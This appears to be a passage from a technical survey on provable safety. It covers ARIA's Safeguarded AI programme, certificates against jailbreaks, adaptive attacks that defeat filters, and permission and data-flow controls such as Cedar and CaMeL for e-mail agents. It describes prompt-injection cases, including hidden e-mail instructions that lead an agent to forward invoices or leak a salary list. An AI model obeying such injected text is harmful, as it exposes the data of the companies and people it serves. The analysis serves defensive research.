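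Omohundro agrees with many of Dickson's individual points but draws a different conclusion. He thinks engineers should design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify arbitrary existing ones. Physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter, and the engineering disciplines have tested models of their own materials and devices. He also expects AI to make proofs easy enough to produce that an untrusted AI can submit a design with a proof, which a small trusted program then checks. His main goal is to secure infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and computer hardware, against attacks by AI.

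Events since then support the part of his reply about proofs. As the previous section described, AI agents have verified a compression library and the core of Signal's protocol. Both are software that people could specify without modelling weather or pedestrians. There is no comparable progress on world models for streets, and the nearly unchanged verdicts at ARCH-COMP suggest that small physical systems have not yet become much easier to verify, even though proofs in Lean now take less work. The ARCH-COMP results are weak evidence, since the competition reused the previous year's benchmarks and only four tools took part.

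### ARIA's programme after two years

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has been testing the idea since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

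ARIA dropped much of this plan as AI advanced faster than it had expected. In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. The programme's director said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he would probably have chosen no winner, because he now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

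Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (January 2026) reported that Dalrymple had told the Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time. He thought the most realistic course was technical work to control and limit the harm. He has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director.

In a thesis dated May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also announces on its *Safeguarded AI* web page that it will not run a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects in that area will continue to their scheduled end. By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range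 from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and cyber defence is urgent, and does not say that world models have failed. Still, the programme is moving from power grids and supply chains towards software and hardware, whose behaviour engineers can specify much more completely.

The thesis keeps physical systems, including power grids controlled by neural networks, as a longer-term goal. Ammann concedes that a direct proof for such a system may be out of reach, and hopes to use *neural certificates* instead. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. A typical example is a function that assigns each state of the system a number that falls at every step, like the energy of a ball rolling to a stop. AI would search for the function, and a small, trusted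 piece of software would check it. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

If the network's estimates are exact, the lane-keeping car's offset from the centre is a simple certificate of this kind, because it halves at every step. If the estimates can be off by 0.9 m, a car in the exact centre may move 0.45 m to one side, so the offset can increase and is no longer a valid certificate. A weaker certificate can still show that the car stays in its lane, but only while the error bound holds.

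## Language models and agents: adversarial text and verified permissions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It generates a whole answer by repeating this step. Even if all the software that runs a chatbot is verified, the chatbot can still give an answer that its developer wanted it to withhold.

Adversarial text takes two main forms. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give a forbidden answer, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in a document that someone else's model will read during a legitimate task. For example, an e-mail to a company could contain a line telling its AI assistant to forward the company's invoices.

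The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, and this format does not force it to treat the document as data rather than instructions. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of systems that look up documents before answering, retrieved text often overrides the system's own instructions.

### Why local robustness transfers badly to text

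The number of differing tokens is the most obvious measure of distance between two texts, but it does not reliably reflect differences in meaning. "Approve the refund" and "refuse the refund" differ by one word and call for opposite actions, while "give her the money back" shares only "the" with the first request and means the same thing. If a model were proven to act the same way after every one-word change, it would have to get at least one of the first two requests wrong.

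Researchers therefore usually certify a narrower property: that a detector keeps flagging a harmful request after small changes. But changing a few words can make the request harmless. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, annotated 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. They estimated that the harmful meaning is sure to survive changes to only about two tokens (2.12 on average).

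An attacker also has no reason to stay near any particular text. The seller in the marketplace needs a photograph that buyers recognise as a gun, but someone who wants a forbidden answer can phrase the question in any way that works. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁷⁰ possible texts of 15 tokens, and only about 2.7 × 10¹¹ of them lie within two substitutions of a given request. Most of the 10⁷⁰ texts are gibberish, but they include every rewording that fits in 15 tokens, and real prompts can be far longer.

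### What researchers have certified

Exact verification does not scale to large language models, so most certificates for them use *randomized smoothing*. The system makes many randomly altered copies of the prompt, runs the model on each, and decides by counting the results. The proof depends on how the system alters the copies, not on the model's weights.

Suppose the system masks each token with probability 0.1, and the detector flags every masked copy of a harmful request. If an attacker replaces d tokens, the masks cover all d replacements in a fraction 0.1ᵈ of the new copies. These copies are identical to masked copies of the original, so the detector flags them too. For d = 2, this guarantees only that it flags at least 1% of the copies. To get a useful certificate, the system has to treat a prompt as harmful even if the detector flags a tiny share of its copies. Chen and colleagues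 set the threshold at 0.0046%, so their certificate covers at most four replacements, since 0.1⁴ is 0.01% and 0.1⁵ is 0.001%.

Real detectors miss some copies of the original. With masking, the average certificate covered 2.00 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o and 1.82 for one based on Llama-3-8B. Each prompt took a million copies. The result also depends heavily on the low threshold. Raising it to 10% reduced the average certificate to zero in a test on a few representative cases. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the harmful meaning could survive an estimated 14.6 changes, but the best certificate for Llama-3-8B covered only 6.84.

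Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger numbers for a specially trained Llama-3-8B. Their system makes copies of the prompt that each keep 70% of the user's tokens, then takes a majority vote across the copies between refusing and complying. They report that, against one well-known attack, the vote stays the same for an average of 14.6 changed tokens. They used 100,000 copies for the certificates and about 450 GPU-hours for the full set of experiments.

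The smoothing argument cannot support that figure. One changed token appears in 70% of the copies, so a model that complied whenever that token was present would comply in at least 70% of them, and the vote would flip. The vote counts therefore cannot certify even one change at this setting. If ρ is the share of copies that contain no changed token, the paper's proof correctly requires the two vote shares to differ by more than 2(1 − ρ). The theorem and the algorithm instead use 1 − 2ρ, which is exactly 1 lower. For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the published condition requires a difference above 0.4 when it should require one above 1.4, which is impossible because vote shares can differ by at most 1.

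Keeping 10% of the tokens would allow valid certificates for up to six changes, but in the paper's tests this cut the model's score on a general-knowledge exam from 67.9% to 34.2%. The defence may still be useful, because it reduced the success rate of the same attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, though this doesn't prove that it resists other attacks. A machine-checked proof would have exposed the error, much as Tobler and colleagues' proof ruled out the flaws in Leino's certifier.

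Other certificates need less computation because they rely on stronger assumptions. The earlier defence SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in copies of the prompt, and its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that the attack success rate falls quickly but does not reach zero. Their guarantee therefore allows for a small success rate. For one attack on Llama2, they assume that it succeeds at most 5% of the time after six characters change, and ten copies are then typically enough to certify a 95% chance of blocking it. The 5% comes from measurements of existing attacks, and the guarantee assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the random copies.

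The Lipschitz method from the verified image certifier also works for text, but only on small networks so far. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measure an attack by the number of characters it inserts, deletes or replaces. Their convolutional networks sort news articles by topic, and certifying each article takes one run. Verified accuracy was 38.80% for one changed character and 13.93% for two.

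Certificates can also cover documents that a system retrieves. In a simple scheme, the model answers separately from each of ten documents and the system takes the majority answer. If eight documents lead to the same answer, that answer still wins by at least six votes to four after an attacker replaces any two documents. RobustRAG guarantees robustness by isolating documents in this way. *PRA-RAG* (2026) criticises the computation needed to run the model so many times and instead bounds how far poisoned documents can shift the meaning of the combined result. Both guarantees depend on most of the documents being unpoisoned.

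A different kind of proof fixes the prompt and bounds the probability that the model's randomly sampled response obeys a rule. *BEAVER* (2025) explores the tree of possible responses and adds up their probabilities. If the responses found so far that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.90, and those that break it have a total of 0.02, the true probability of obeying it lies between 0.90 and 0.98. Further search narrows the range. The bound is sound, but a reworded prompt needs a new calculation.

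### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most defences in use come with no certificate, only test results. Chen and colleagues compared two attackers on Llama-2-7B. One prepared the attack on the undefended model, and the other prepared it on the complete system, defence included. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that the model refused:

| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker adapts to it |
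|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Reject improbable text | 70% | 0% |
| Add examples of refusals | 94% | 0% |
| Remind the model to behave responsibly | 100% | 0% |
| Add a protective text tuned in advance | 98% | 2% |
| Replace random tokens | 100% | 86% |
| Mask random tokens | 100% | 88% |

The adaptive attacker has full access to the model, which many real attackers lack, and the test identifies refusals by looking for typical phrases. But a defence that had looked perfect still failed completely once the attacker accounted for it. Chen and colleagues also distrust the high numbers for the random defences. Randomness makes successful attacks harder to find but does not eliminate them, and the attacker may add 20 tokens, which is enough to change a request's meaning.

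Formal analysis has also produced negative results for some filters. A *guardrail classifier* is a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless. It converts the text into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and then applies a linear classifier like `classify`, so the lowest score in any box of representations has an exact formula. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies this formula to three classifiers, the largest built on Llama-3.1-8B. In every configuration, the box meant to contain harmful text also contained points that the classifier would label harmless. This does not establish a working attack, because those points may not correspond to any actual text.

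### Vassilev's argument about finite guardrails

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that better filters cannot completely solve the problem. NIST, the US standards institute where he works, publicised the result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Every text has a shortest program that prints it. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to the start of a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt. For any n, only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so some forbidden prompts can only be printed by programs longer than n bits.

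Suppose every true statement of this kind had a proof that the checker could verify. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a proof that some prompt x needs more than n bits, and print x. Most of the search program is the same for every n, and writing down n = 1,000,000 takes 20 bits. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits would print a prompt that was proved to need more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so some of these true statements have no proof that the checker can verify.

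This version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. A second version allows a finite input length but assumes far fewer rules than possible prompts. Both concern systems containing information that users must not extract by prompting.

Vassilev's proof does not establish its conclusion that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts evade it. The proof relies on an unprovable statement about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt x, but a filter can block x without knowing that length. By Vassilev's own definition, x is among the prompts the policy blocks. The rule "refuse every prompt" is also a finite guardrail that no prompt defeats, though it makes the system useless. The conclusion is plausible for filters that have to judge the meaning of free text and still let useful requests through. The evidence for this is mainly that past defences have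 been broken, including in a public competition, cited by Vassilev, in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

An *agent* is a system in which a language model can act, for example by sending e-mail or running programs. For agents that write programs, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no set of rules backed by machine-checkable evidence can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action and reject all the others. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and e-mail a file to a stranger if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics,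 is true.

That theorem applies to judging a program before it runs. A check made when a message is sent doesn't have to predict what the program will do, so it works whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. It blocks the message if the address doesn't satisfy a rule.

### An e-mail agent that cannot send files outside the company

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its mail and files, with the rule that no file may leave the company. The model only proposes actions, such as "send this file to this address", and ordinary code decides whether to carry them out. Amazon's Cedar is a language for such permission rules, with an engine that evaluates them. The rule could read:

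```cedar
permit (principal == Agent::"mail", action == Action::"sendFile", resource)
when { ["example.com"].containsAll(context.recipientDomains) };
```

It lets the agent send a file if every recipient's address ends in the company's domain. Cedar's designers proved in Lean that a request succeeds only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. If this is the only rule that permits sending files, the system satisfies

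G(file sent implies every recipient is at example.com)

for every possible sequence of model outputs. Like the shield on the car, the check works whatever the network proposes, and it has the advantage that the mail program knows the true address.

The Lean proof is about a model of the engine, so the engine itself, which is written in Rust, remains in the trusted base. The developers compare the model and the engine on large numbers of random inputs, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues describe in *How We Built Cedar* (2024). The proofs uncovered 4 bugs, and random testing uncovered 21 more.

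The guarantee also requires that the agent has no other way to send data out, which an isolating operating system should enforce, and that ordinary code rather than the model extracts the domain from the actual address. A message to an internal mailing list with outside members would still comply with the rule but violate the company's intention.

Now an outsider sends the company an e-mail with hidden instructions, and the model follows them:

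| What the deceived model does | Response of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the salary list to an outside address | denied | the file stays inside |
| Sends the salary list to all staff | allowed | the wrong colleagues get it |
| Copies the salaries into the text of an outside e-mail | not covered, since no file is attached | the data leaves the company |
| Reports that a contract ends in June when it ends in March | nothing to check | the user misses a deadline |

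No wording of the hidden instructions can change the first row. The company could also forbid all outside e-mail, which would close the gap in the third row but make the agent useless for dealing with customers.

### Tracking where data came from

Another way to close that gap is to keep a record of the origin of every piece of data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, do this in a system called CaMeL. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model reads untrusted documents but cannot take any action. If the user asks the agent to send Anna the minutes of Tuesday's meeting and says that her address is in them, the program might be:

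```python
minutes = find_file("minutes, Tuesday")
address = ask_reader("What is Anna's address?", minutes)
send_file(to=address, file=minutes)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the second model. An attacker who has edited the minutes can make that model return a false address but cannot add a fourth line to the program, because the first model never sees the minutes. The interpreter records that `address` came from a file that other people can edit. A policy can then require the user to confirm any recipient address taken from such a source.

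The interpreter also records who may read each value. If only the personnel department may read the salary list, only that department may read a summary that combines the list with the minutes. A policy that compares these permissions with the recipients stops the agent from copying salaries into an outside e-mail or sending the list to all staff.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle e-mail, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. The guarantees follow from CaMeL's design, but its interpreter is a research prototype without a machine-checked proof.

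CaMeL has trouble when the right plan depends on a document. If the user writes "do what Anna asks in her last e-mail", the planning model would have to read that e-mail, and anyone who can write to the user could then influence the plan. Fides, a related system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is more flexible. It hides untrusted text from the planning model until the model retrieves it. Fides then treats the model's later actions as untrusted and can block risky ones.

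Neither method makes the model's reading of a document reliable. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL does not prevent an attack that only makes a summary false. The agent can still send Anna the wrong file if she has permission to read it.

Pérez-Acle applied a crude but checkable rule to every possible version of some very small abstract programs to measure how many safe ones it would reject. The rule rejects any program containing the forbidden action, even in a part that never runs. It accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Office rules are different, but they also block legitimate work, so companies add exceptions.

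For example, the company's outside auditor may need the accounts every quarter. An exception for the auditor's address also lets a deceived model send the auditor the salary list, unless the rule names the permitted files. Somebody then has to label those files and keep the labels up to date. Cedar can translate rules into logical formulas, and a solver can check whether a new version of the rules permits anything the old one did not. The company still has to decide whether the auditor should receive a particular file. If the agent asks the user each time instead, users may get into the habit of approving everything, as Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge.
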